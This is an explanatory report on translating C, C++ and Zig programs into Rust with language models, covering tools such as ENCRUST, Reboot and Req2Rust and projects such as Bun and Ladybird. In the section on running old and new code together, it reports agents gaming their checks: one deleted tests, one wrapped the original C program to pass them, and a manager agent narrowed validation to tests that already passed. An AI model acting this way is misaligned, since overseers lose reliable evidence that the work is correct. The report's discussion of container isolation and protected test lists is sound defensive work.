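C2Rust, the most widely used rule-based translator, avoids these questions by turning each C pointer into an unchecked Rust pointer. Its output usually behaves like the original, but it is almost entirely unsafe Rust and keeps all the original memory errors. It is also hard to read. In an example from Wallach, a C program that greets the user in a single statement becomes about 30 lines of Rust.

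C2Rust also reproduces that program's failure when the user supplies no name. A hand-written Rust version prints a greeting without a name. That behaviour is better, but someone has to decide whether the change is acceptable.

Rule-based translation can also fail. C2Rust translated six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) into Rust that was roughly 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as the original C. Four of the translations passed every test, one failed three of its 187 tests, and one failed all 154 because C2Rust mishandled variable-length structures.

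A model can translate C directly into safe, readable Rust because it can often infer what the programmer meant. Larger programs are harder to translate. Arvinte and Cornelius used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. Their tool gave the model one function or data structure at a time, about 4,600 in all, at an average of 55 cents each. The translation was 116,000 lines of safe Rust that compiled, but commands such as `git blame` crashed immediately.

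They had left out the project's tests to see how hard the repair would be. A developer working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed eight hours and about $6.50 of model use to get the official benchmark script running without a crash. One mistake was comparing two memory addresses instead of their contents. In other places, the model had left file operations as empty placeholders, which compile without errors.

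Hybrid approaches start with the working but unsafe Rust program that C2Rust generates, then have a model replace it piece by piece. Because the program works at the start, tests can show which replacement broke it.

### ENCRUST replaces one function at a time

Sim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *ENCRUST*, describe a hybrid that keeps the whole program running throughout. It works as follows:

1. C2Rust translates the C program into unsafe Rust.
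2. ENCRUST sorts the functions so that each one comes after the functions it calls.
3. For each data structure that contains pointers, the model writes a safe counterpart and code to convert between the two. The old structure stays, because untranslated functions still need it.
4. The model rewrites each function as a safe inner function and a wrapper. ENCRUST compiles the entire program and runs all the tests. After five failed attempts it restores the unsafe version and moves on.
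5. Ordinary software removes the wrappers where it can, so that callers use the safe functions directly.
6. An agent with 17 tools for searching, editing and testing works on what remains, such as variables shared across many files.

The wrapper in step 4 makes gradual replacement possible. Here is a shortened version of the paper's example, a function that counts quotation marks:

```rust
fn quotearg_safe(name: &CStr, count: &mut c_int) { /* new code */ }

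unsafe extern "C" fn quotearg(name: *const c_char, count: *mut c_int) {
    let name = CStr::from_ptr(name);
    let count = &mut *count;
    quotearg_safe(name, count)
}
```

The wrapper keeps the old name and pointer types, so the rest of the program can call it as before. It converts the pointers and passes them to the inner function, which the model can then write without changing every caller at the same time.

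The conversion code in step 3 must copy data instead of taking it over. If safe Rust took over a piece of text, it would release the memory when it finished, even if an old function was still using it. The translation could then introduce a use-after-free that the C program didn't have.

ENCRUST has no step where a person makes design decisions, and fixed rules settle some of them instead. For a shared variable, the agent picks the simplest safe replacement from a list, such as a constant if the variable never changes or a lock if several parts of the code change a complex value. If the model can't work out an array's length, it assumes a cautious fixed length and leaves a "FIXME" comment. Developers should look for these comments, since a wrong guess could cut off real data.

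Sim and colleagues tested ENCRUST with GPT-4o, an old model, on 15 C programs totaling about 198,000 lines. Every translation passed all its tests, and together they had 38% fewer unsafe lines than C2Rust's output. About 86,000 unsafe lines remained, so the translations kept much of the original risk of memory errors.

The tests ran only 945 of the 2,366 functions. For the rest, "passed" means little more than that the new code compiled. The paper's example includes a difference in behavior that compiling could miss. Its inner function treats a name that isn't valid UTF-8 as empty and so counts no quotation marks in it, while a C function that counts bytes would find them.

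### Reboot rebuilds the program feature by feature

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, take a different approach with Reboot, a system that allows no unsafe Rust and lets its agents redesign the program. The researchers, most of them at Amazon or the National University of Singapore, chose interpreters because these often run untrusted code. Features such as exception handling touch many parts of an interpreter, so translating one function at a time would tie the Rust version to the C program's structure.

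Reboot first makes the C program smaller. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter of 17,000 lines, agents listed the features and planned an order for removing them. They then removed features step by step, testing each reduced version, until the interpreter could only print text. Other agents translated that version into Rust and restored the features one level at a time, using the matching C version as a guide.

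In one level, for example, the agents restored regular expressions, which search text for patterns, without a person having to step in. The translating agent wrote about 1,500 lines for the core of the feature, after which 122 of 168 tests passed. Four more rounds brought the number to 129, 143, 150 and finally 168. A validating agent reran the tests and looked for cheating, such as answers written directly into the code. A reviewing agent then found 11 compiler warnings and sent the work back.

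A manager agent chooses which agent works next, but ordinary software enforces the order, so the manager can't skip the tests or the review. When the agents get stuck, the manager asks for help, which happened 125 times across six interpreters. Another agent answered 96 of the requests, and one of the researchers answered the other 29, spending about five minutes on each. Most of the answers were reminders of the rules, for example that every test has to pass, and only three settled design questions.

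The clearest design decisions concerned picoc, which interprets a subset of C. When the reviewing agent found 83 blocks of unsafe Rust, the translating agent replied that they were unavoidable because picoc lets its users call the operating system directly. The researcher disagreed and told it to use existing safe libraries. That left four blocks, two of them for `fork`, which duplicates a running program, and `ftruncate`, which changes the length of an open file. The researcher decided to have the new picoc refuse both calls with an error message.

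As a result, some programs that ran on the old picoc won't run on the new one. Another owner might reasonably have kept two small unsafe blocks and full compatibility. The choice depends on what picoc's users need, which can't be determined from the tests.

| | C2Rust | ENCRUST | Reboot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The C program | C2Rust's output | A reduced C program |
| Unsafe Rust in the result | Nearly all of it | 38% fewer unsafe lines than C2Rust | None |
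| Structure of the result | Follows the C | Mostly follows the C | Agents may redesign it |
| Human help in the trials | Repairs to the build and output | None during translation | 1 to 11 short answers per program |

Reboot's translations, made with Claude Sonnet 4.5, each took 28 to 90 hours and cost $463 to $1,782. They passed every test the agents had seen but only 62–92% of those the agents had not. They took 1.2 to 2.6 times as long as the C versions to run each program's whole test suite.

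To measure the gain in security, the researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated the code into Rust. Fourteen disappeared, and four became less dangerous failures, mostly crashes. With the other two, hostile input could still make the program call itself until it ran out of stack memory. No memory corruption remained. Rust may not account for all of the improvement, since the model could have seen the published fixes in training.

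Ordinary mistakes can stop a Rust program too. Wallach notes that a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 came from Rust code that assumed a value was present when it wasn't.

### Req2Rust and the extra difficulty of C++

C++ leaves more behaviour implicit than C. For example, when an object goes out of use, C++ automatically runs its destructor, code that may close a file or notify another part of the program, even though the source contains no call to it at that point. Templates, from which the compiler generates code for different types, and classes that inherit behaviour from other classes also spread the logic across more of the source.

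In *Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes two documents before translating any code. The first lists the behaviour that must survive, including error handling and effects on other parts of the program, without reference to C++ syntax. The second is a design for the Rust version that assigns each requirement to a file and a function. The system then writes the code and repairs it using feedback on compiler errors, differences from the listed requirements, and avoidable unsafe code.

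The researchers compared Req2Rust with Claude Code, running both on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On seven C++ projects, Req2Rust's translations passed 91.9% of tests on average, compared with 69.5% for Claude Code. On five modules of OpenHarmony, a large open-source operating system, the figures were 87.9% and 45.4%.

One project accounts for much of the gap on the first set. On a messaging library, Claude Code passed 3.3% of the tests and Req2Rust passed all of them. Claude Code had changed how other programs create and read messages, and the tests relied on the original way. This is a real failure for a library, because its users would have to change their own code, but it doesn't show that the rest of the translation was wrong. The percentages for all seven projects are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 tests per project, a small number for programs of 5,000 to 15,000 lines.

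The comparison with the written requirements accounted for most of the pass rate. Without it, all seven translations still compiled, but the average pass rate fell to 28.1%. In the messaging library, the version translated without this check recorded that an operation had finished and woke the code waiting for it. But it never called the notification function that a program using the library can supply, and it didn't remove the finished operation from the client's records.

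Req2Rust also produced more unsafe code than Claude Code. In OpenHarmony this was partly a good sign, because the new modules have to call window and graphics services that remain in C++, and Rust treats such calls as unsafe. Claude Code often replaced these services with local imitations, which required less unsafe code but were useless to the rest of the system. A translation with fewer unsafe lines can therefore be worse.

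### Running old and new code together

Translation needs a different environment from patching. The agent may run for days, and it needs runnable builds of both the C and Rust versions, because the C program's output is often the only definition of correct behaviour.

Intel's tool, IDEAS, can also test a half-finished translation. Whenever the model translates a function, it also writes a C-compatible wrapper, and the tool replaces the original function in the C program with the Rust code. The mixed program must pass the tests before the work continues. Conventional software generates the wrapper's declaration, and the tool rejects any answer that changes even one byte of it, because the remaining C code depends on it. The wrappers contain unsafe Rust, but the owner can delete them once no C code needs them.

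Many old projects have few tests, and C has no standard way to write them. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. The model worked in an isolated container without administrator rights and could see only one library at a time. Its tests exercised a median of 91% of the branches (alternative paths through the code) at a median cost of $4.20 per library. Translations guided by these tests did as well as those guided by experts' tests. However, the libraries had at most 3,500 lines, and tests derived from running the C program will also preserve its bugs.

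When tests are the only specification, an agent that changes them also changes what the translated program is required to do. In the mujs translation, Reboot's validating agent removed 21 tests on the grounds that they needed features that didn't exist yet. The researcher had to tell it to put them back.

An agent that can run the original program may also use it to cheat. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues tried to translate pocketpy, a Python interpreter of 23,000 lines, all at once, without first reducing its features. The agent wrote a Rust program that ran the original C program. After the system caught this, the manager agent eventually gave up. In a second attempt, the researchers removed the manager's option to give up, and it told the validating agent to check only the tests that already passed. Running the final tests in a container without the C program would prevent the first trick.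 To prevent the second, the list of tests has to be stored where no agent can edit it.

Reboot follows part of this advice. Each agent works in its own container, the manager can read the code but not change it, and the logs stay outside the containers. The system saves a copy after every step so that it can recover when an agent damages its files.

### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) is the largest public effort in the field. It aims to automate translation at the quality a skilled Rust developer would achieve. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025.

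The teams combine models with older techniques in different proportions. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that a group from Wisconsin–Madison, Berkeley, Edinburgh and Illinois received $5 million for ForCLift, which is meant to produce translations that software can prove correct. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes two tools from Galois, Immunant and two universities. CRISP rewrites code in small steps, using program analysis to restrict what the model may change, and CLEAR checks whether the C and Rust versions behave alike. Intel's IDEAS leaves all the translation to a model, but ordinary software controls what input the model gets and where its output goes.

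MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists four measures in rough order of importance: correct behaviour, safety, speed and natural Rust style. The teams receive some test programs six months before an evaluation but do not see the others in advance. By September 2026 the laboratory had released two sets of small programs and three larger projects.

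A translation counts as correct if its output, error messages and exit code match those of the compiled C program on every test. This rule doesn't work for the flaws that motivate the programme. When the `greet` program from the first section receives a 40-letter name, the C standard doesn't define the result, and nobody wants the Rust version to reproduce the overflow. The laboratory leaves such inputs out of the automatic scores and assesses them separately. It considers a silent change of behaviour the worst response, but says it is unclear which response is best.

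Safety is also hard to score automatically. The laboratory counts operations that require unsafe Rust, not just the lines inside unsafe blocks. Even so, one team's tool produced a safe function together with an unsafe wrapper that did all the work itself. Only a person reading the code could tell that the safe function was never called.

Lincoln Laboratory publishes the teams' results on its website. But *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on a rival translation system, notes that the laboratory's report on an early set of 150 programs pools failure rates across teams, so outsiders can't tell which team failed on a given program. Wallach thought it too early to call any team a winner or a loser.

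Intel has released its own figures for the 80 projects in the second set, each between 150 and 3,000 lines long. Without feedback from tests, IDEAS produced translations that passed every test for 73 projects using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63 using GPT-5.4. With feedback, the numbers rose to 75 and 70. Intel appears to have used the same tests for feedback and scoring, so the results without feedback are a fairer measure. Those results are still high, but some projects had only one test.

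Wallach expects that, even as models improve, showing that a Rust translation matches the original C will remain harder than producing it. TRACTOR has to persuade maintainers to abandon C code they have trusted for years, and many of them lack a good enough test suite to show that the Rust version does the same job.

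## How faithful AI translations have proved

Researchers who build translation systems usually report how many translations compile, how many tests they pass, how much unsafe Rust they contain and how fast they run. A translation can do well on all four and still give wrong answers. Rust programmers also have to be able to maintain it, which is harder to measure.

### What the usual measures miss

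A Rust program that obeys the language's rules will compile even if it doesn't do what it was meant to do. In the Req2Rust trials described in the previous section, Claude Code's translations of all five OpenHarmony modules compiled, but Wang and colleagues found that its version of the notification service passed none of the tests. The C++ service could change some of a device's status flags without changing the others, but Claude Code had replaced this with a function that just stored a new status.

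How faithful a translation appears depends on the tests used to check it. Wang and colleagues had Reboot's agents translate the JavaScript interpreter mujs twice, once feature by feature and once all at once. Both Rust versions passed all 187 tests the agents had been given, but on 9,853 tests from Test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, the feature-by-feature version passed 84% and the other passed 36%. A translation can also score well while incomplete. Claude Code's translation of fkYAML, a library for reading configuration files, passed 96.7% of its tests even though it lacked a public function for stepping through lists.

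The share of unsafe code in a translation is a poor guide to its correctness. When the Req2Rust researchers removed the step that reduces unsafe code, the unsafe share rose from 1.8% to 5.0%, but the translations passed the same share of tests. A low share can also mean that the translation has left out calls to other software, as happened in OpenHarmony.

Speed comparisons depend on build settings. Rust checks array bounds in every build, while C normally doesn't, so these safety checks account for part of any slowdown. For five of Reboot's six interpreters, the median test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long as in C. A translation can also be fast because it skips some of the original program's work.

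Researchers mostly have rough indicators of maintainability, such as length. Reboot's translation of mujs has about 16,000 lines, slightly fewer than the original C, while C2Rust's has 46,000. Timing Rust programmers as they fix a few bugs in a translation would be more informative.

### Eleven systems tested again

The most thorough check of published translations, *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, November 2026), surveyed 34 systems that use language models. In 25 of them, the model revises its Rust after seeing how it runs on some inputs, but only six reported results on inputs the model had not seen. Only one of the 34 had tested its correctness check on translations known to be wrong.

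For eleven systems, both the original C code and the Rust translation had been released in a form that outsiders could run. Hassnain ran both versions on generated inputs and compared all their output, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. Each mistake in the Rust that caused a wrong output or a crash counted as one defect, however many inputs triggered it.

The released translations from all 11 systems included defective ones. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 of the nearly 1,000 functions, libraries and programs tested, so roughly seven in eight showed no defect. Of the 160, 93 were errors on ordinary inputs and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust code matched a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C program's behavior. Those 12 translations are unfaithful, but some owners might prefer them.

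The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, and 56 of those had an error on ordinary inputs. The table shows seven of the 11 systems. The last column gives the share of planted bugs that Hassnain's tests caught.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by its own check | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | At least 60–78% |
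| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |

For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that would have revealed the defect. One of VERT's translations was supposed to calculate hexagonal numbers. The C program returns

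*n*(2*n* − 1),

but the Rust program adds the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*². For *n* = 3, the C program returns 15 and the Rust program 9. VERT had approved the translation with a model checker, a tool that tries to prove a statement for every input within set limits. But the tool never reached the line that compares the two results. It also tried only 0 and 1 on its copy of the C program, and the two formulas agree for both. None of VERT's 90 recorded passes of this kind had reached the comparison.

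Three other checks ran an input that exposed an error but covered only part of the result. In a poker program from SACTOR, an unfinished function returned "true" for every card. The test printed a failure message but exited with the code for success, and SACTOR read only the exit code.

Checks caught the errors when they compared complete outputs on an input that exposed the faulty behavior. FLOURINE's check rejected all six of its defective files, but the researchers mistakenly released them as successes.

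### Which differences counted as defects

If a C program does something the language standard sets no result for, such as the overflow in `greet`, its behaviour is undefined. Any Rust result is then consistent with the C program, so a difference between the two doesn't show that the translation is wrong.

Hassnain therefore counted a difference only if the C program passed three checks on the same input. It had to run without sanitizer errors for memory misuse or undefined behaviour when built with each of two compilers. It had to give identical results at three levels of compiler optimisation, because a program that reads memory before setting it may give different output at different levels. It also had to behave the same whether the compiler treated characters as signed or unsigned numbers.

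Hassnain also excluded inputs that the original program's documentation forbids. Hassnain dropped 20 of 180 candidate defects in total, most because of undefined behaviour or forbidden inputs. Hassnain wrote some of the exclusion rules after seeing the cases they cover, but those rules removed only three candidates.

The study has a single author, and Claude Code helped write the test programs, sort the differences into defects and draft the paper. As a check, Hassnain labelled a sample of 12 cases without seeing the AI's labels. The two sets of labels matched on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but differed on whether to count two of the 12 cases, so another researcher might get a somewhat different total from 160.

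The true number of defects is probably higher, because the tests missed many bugs that Hassnain planted in translations that matched the C. Each bug was one small change, such as swapping an operator or changing a constant by one. The share of these bugs that the tests caught ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust to 91% for PtrTrans, another of the 11 systems. Most of the bugs missed in C2SaferRust's translations were in code that the test inputs never ran.

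Many of the systems used models that are now old. VERT and FLOURINE date from 2024, and the RustAssure translations in the re-test came from GPT-4o, so the defect counts are weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes. The results about the checks should be less dated, because using a stronger model doesn't add a comparison that a check leaves out.

### A `tail` that counts lines

Memory safety does not prevent every mistake that matters for security. The standard program `tail` prints the end of a file, and `tail -c 3` prints the last three bytes. C2SaferRust's version prints the last three lines. The mistake looks roughly like this:

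```rust
static mut COUNT_LINES: bool = true;   // tail reads this when it prints

fn parse_option(option: &str) {
    let mut count_lines = true;        // a new, separate variable
    if option == "-c" {
        count_lines = false;           // lost when the function ends
    }
}
```

The C program stores the user's choice in a variable that the rest of the program can read. The Rust version stores it in a new local variable, which disappears when the function ends, so `tail` keeps its default of counting lines.

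Suppose a support tool uses `tail -c 200` to attach the last 200 bytes of a log to a public bug report. With the faulty version, it would attach the last 200 lines instead. If a line averages 100 bytes, that is 100 times as much text, and it might include customers' names or login tokens. Neither the Rust compiler nor a sanitizer would report an error, because the program never accesses memory it shouldn't.

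A library translated by His2Trans has a similar error. One of its functions should append a given number of bytes from a text but ignores the number, so a request to append one byte of "hello" appends all five. A program that relied on the limit to keep part of a text private would disclose that part.

C2SaferRust's log recorded the faulty `tail` as passing its tests. When Hassnain reran those tests on the released version, one failed because of this defect. By then, the Reboot paper had compared its own `tail` with C2SaferRust's and repeated the claim that all of C2SaferRust's tests passed, noting that this result came directly from the earlier paper.

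### Flaws that survive translation

A faithful translation can also carry over vulnerabilities that were already in the C program. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six models, of which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did best. On 2,653 small C programs from programming contests, GPT-4o's translations passed all the tests for 54% of programs on the first attempt and 80% after repeated repairs. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so these success rates are now mainly of historical interest.

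An automatic analysis tool reported 10,375 possible vulnerabilities in the C programs, including buffer and arithmetic overflows. Three tools for finding memory errors and undefined behaviour reported none in the Rust translations. But when Farrukh and colleagues read some of the Rust code, they found that arithmetic overflows often remained.

An arithmetic overflow happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. Suppose a shop stores totals in cents as 32-bit numbers, and a customer orders 4,295 items at $10,000 each. The total should be about $43 million, but the number wraps around and the shop charges $327.04. By default, Rust stops the program at an overflow in debug builds, which developers use for testing, but lets the number wrap around in release builds, which users get. Rust has functions that check for overflow in every build, but only 0.15% of the correct translations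 used them.

Safe Rust limits the damage when an integer overflow makes a program reserve too little memory, because bounds checks stop the program if it tries to go past the end of that memory. One of the 20 old flaws in the Reboot study of mujs is an integer overflow. It stops the debug build of the Rust translation, while the release build continues with the wrapped number but corrupts no memory.

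Models can also introduce a new crash. While translating a program that keeps records in sorted order, GPT-4o had to convert a C loop that counts downwards:

```c
for (i = leaf->num_keys; i > insertion_point; i--) { ... }
```

It wrote this:

```rust
for i in ((*leaf).num_keys .. insertion_point).rev() { ... }
```

A Rust range has to start at its lower end, even if the program then reverses it. When one record is stored and a new one is inserted at position 0, the range runs from 1 to 0 and is empty, so the program doesn't move the old record out of the way. It also leaves a null pointer behind, and a later search follows that pointer and crashes. The crash is possible only because the translation still uses unsafe pointers.

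Redesigning a program can replace one weakness with another. The C version of mujs finds unused memory with its own garbage collector, which has had vulnerabilities. Reboot's version instead counts the references to each object. This removes those bugs, but the program never frees a group of objects that refer to one another. A hostile script could probably use up the computer's memory by creating many such groups.

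### Ladybird's JavaScript compiler

Ladybird is a new web browser that a non-commercial project is writing mostly in C++. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. That part turns JavaScript into bytecode, simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. The translation came to about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks, while Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand.

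Kling, who founded the project, chose what to translate and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Kling then asked different models to look for mistakes in the result. The Rust version had to produce bytecode identical to the C++ version's, and it did so on 52,898 tests from Test262 and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for every script.

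A compiler suits this method unusually well because the same script should always produce the same bytecode. A web server's output may depend on timing or on other users, so two correct versions can produce different results.

Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default on all platforms in February and deleted the old version, about 20,000 lines of C++, in March. The project does not appear to have published a count of bugs traced to the translation. Ladybird had not reached its first alpha release by July, so it had far fewer users than an established browser.

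Kling's translation also brings only a limited gain in security, because the translated compiler doesn't manage ArrayBuffer, a block of memory that scripts can read and write while they run. According to Ladybird (2026), almost every exploit demonstrated against the browser has used ArrayBuffer. Ladybird has since confined ArrayBuffer contents to a reserved region, so a stray access can reach other buffers there but nothing outside it. By July the project had also moved much of its page-layout code to Rust.

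### Bun, from Zig to Rust

Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, was originally written mainly in Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how Bun was translated to Rust with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the account also advertises the company's model.

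Copies of Claude, about 64 at a time, translated 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Before starting, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to matching Zig patterns with Rust ones and had agents work out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448.

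Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found that the program would free a block of memory while another library was still using it, and that the library would then free it again. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences and read much of the code alongside the original, but didn't review all of it.

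| | Ladybird's JavaScript compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | C++ | Zig |
| Size in Rust | About 25,000 lines | About 780,000 lines |
| Time | About two weeks | 11 days, then 14 weeks to a stable release |
| Comparison | Identical bytecode, 65,359 tests | Existing test suite, about 60,000 tests on Linux |
| Reviewers | Kling and several models | Sumner and at least two AI reviewers per change |
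| Known errors from the translation | No count published | 19 by July, all fixed |

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions without changes. The Rust code passed all of them on every platform before Sumner merged it on 14 May. Still, by early July Sumner had counted 19 errors that the translation introduced.

Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. Here is a simplified example:

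```rust
debug_assert!(add_file(&mut graph) == expected);
```

In Zig, the equivalent line calls `add_file` in every build, but Rust removes the whole line, including the call, from release builds. As a result, Bun's development server sometimes failed to update a page after a file changed, but only in release builds.

Another error involved the list in which Bun stores long filenames. An agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The Rust version crashed, whereas the Zig version would have written past the end of the list on macOS and Linux, where it ran without bounds checks.

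### Undefined behaviour behind a safe function

About 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside unsafe blocks in July, but that figure understates how much code depends on them. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a complaint filed on GitHub within two days of the merge. Rust normally tracks how long each reference stays valid, but a function for storing file paths discarded that information, so code with no unsafe blocks could call it and then use released memory. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which warns programmers who call it but doesn't by itself correct the incorrect calls.

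The complaint relied on Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and reports undefined behaviour. Three days after the merge, Bun's developers set up Miri tests for part of the code and fixed another serious error of this kind, according to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026). Rust's developers caution that Miri checks only the runs it observes and can't show that code is free of undefined behaviour.

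Anthropic's Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise. Bun ran 2–5% faster in benchmarks. In a test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB, although the developers had also improved their leak-detection tools.

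Bun (2026) released the first stable Rust version on 20 August. The 19 known errors were found before that release, so they don't include any that users found later. An October update fixed 166 issues, according to Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), but nobody seems to have published how many came from the translation.

Opinions differ on whether people can maintain the translated code. Sumner says the Rust code feels familiar to anyone who knew the Zig code, because the agents translated it so literally. However, Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, describes the original Zig code as "hacks on top of hacks" and complains of misused assertions. Kelley created Zig and has a stake in the argument, but a literal translation would carry over such problems.

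The developers' way of working has also changed. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a longtime user frustrated by repeated delays to the release, counted 15,800 changes in a month from Bun's automated agent and 790 from Sumner. More than 5,000 proposed changes were still open. The counts are weak evidence of quality, but no small team could read that many changes closely.

### Before retiring the old code

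A reviewer should ask for test results from the exact version that users will get. Rerunning the tests on the released files would have caught the problem with C2SaferRust's `tail` and FLOURINE's mislabelled files. The tests should also cover release builds, since Bun's development-server error didn't appear in debug builds.

The comparison should cover every output and include inputs the agents never saw. Good choices are empty files, invalid text, very large numbers and, if privacy rules allow, inputs recorded from real use. Nine of the 26 defective translations that ACTOR accepted crashed only on invalid text or missing input. The comparison should also include old proof-of-concept inputs to check whether known vulnerabilities are gone.

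The tests themselves also need checking. Anthropic's guide to large migrations recommends running them on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail. The share of planted bugs they catch also gives a rough estimate of how many real defects remain. If the tests catch 60% of planted bugs and have found six real defects, there were probably about ten in total, which leaves about four. The true number may be higher, because real defects are often harder to find than planted ones.

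Some differences from the C original will be deliberate, and the owner should approve a written list of them. The list should state what the new program does with inputs that used to cause undefined behaviour, and whether release builds stop on arithmetic overflow. Stopping is safer for a payment system but lets an attacker shut down a service by triggering an overflow. The reviewer needs a reason for each block of unsafe code and should check the safe functions that rely on it.

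Before accepting the program, its maintainers should fix a few bugs in it without using a model. If they can't, they will depend on the model's supplier for every urgent repair.

Where possible, the two versions should then run side by side on real work, as in Ladybird, with only one allowed to send messages or change data. How long this should last depends on the old program's flaws, because users stay exposed to them until it is retired. After that, developers can keep a working build of the old version in an isolated environment and compare the Rust version with it whenever someone reports a difference.
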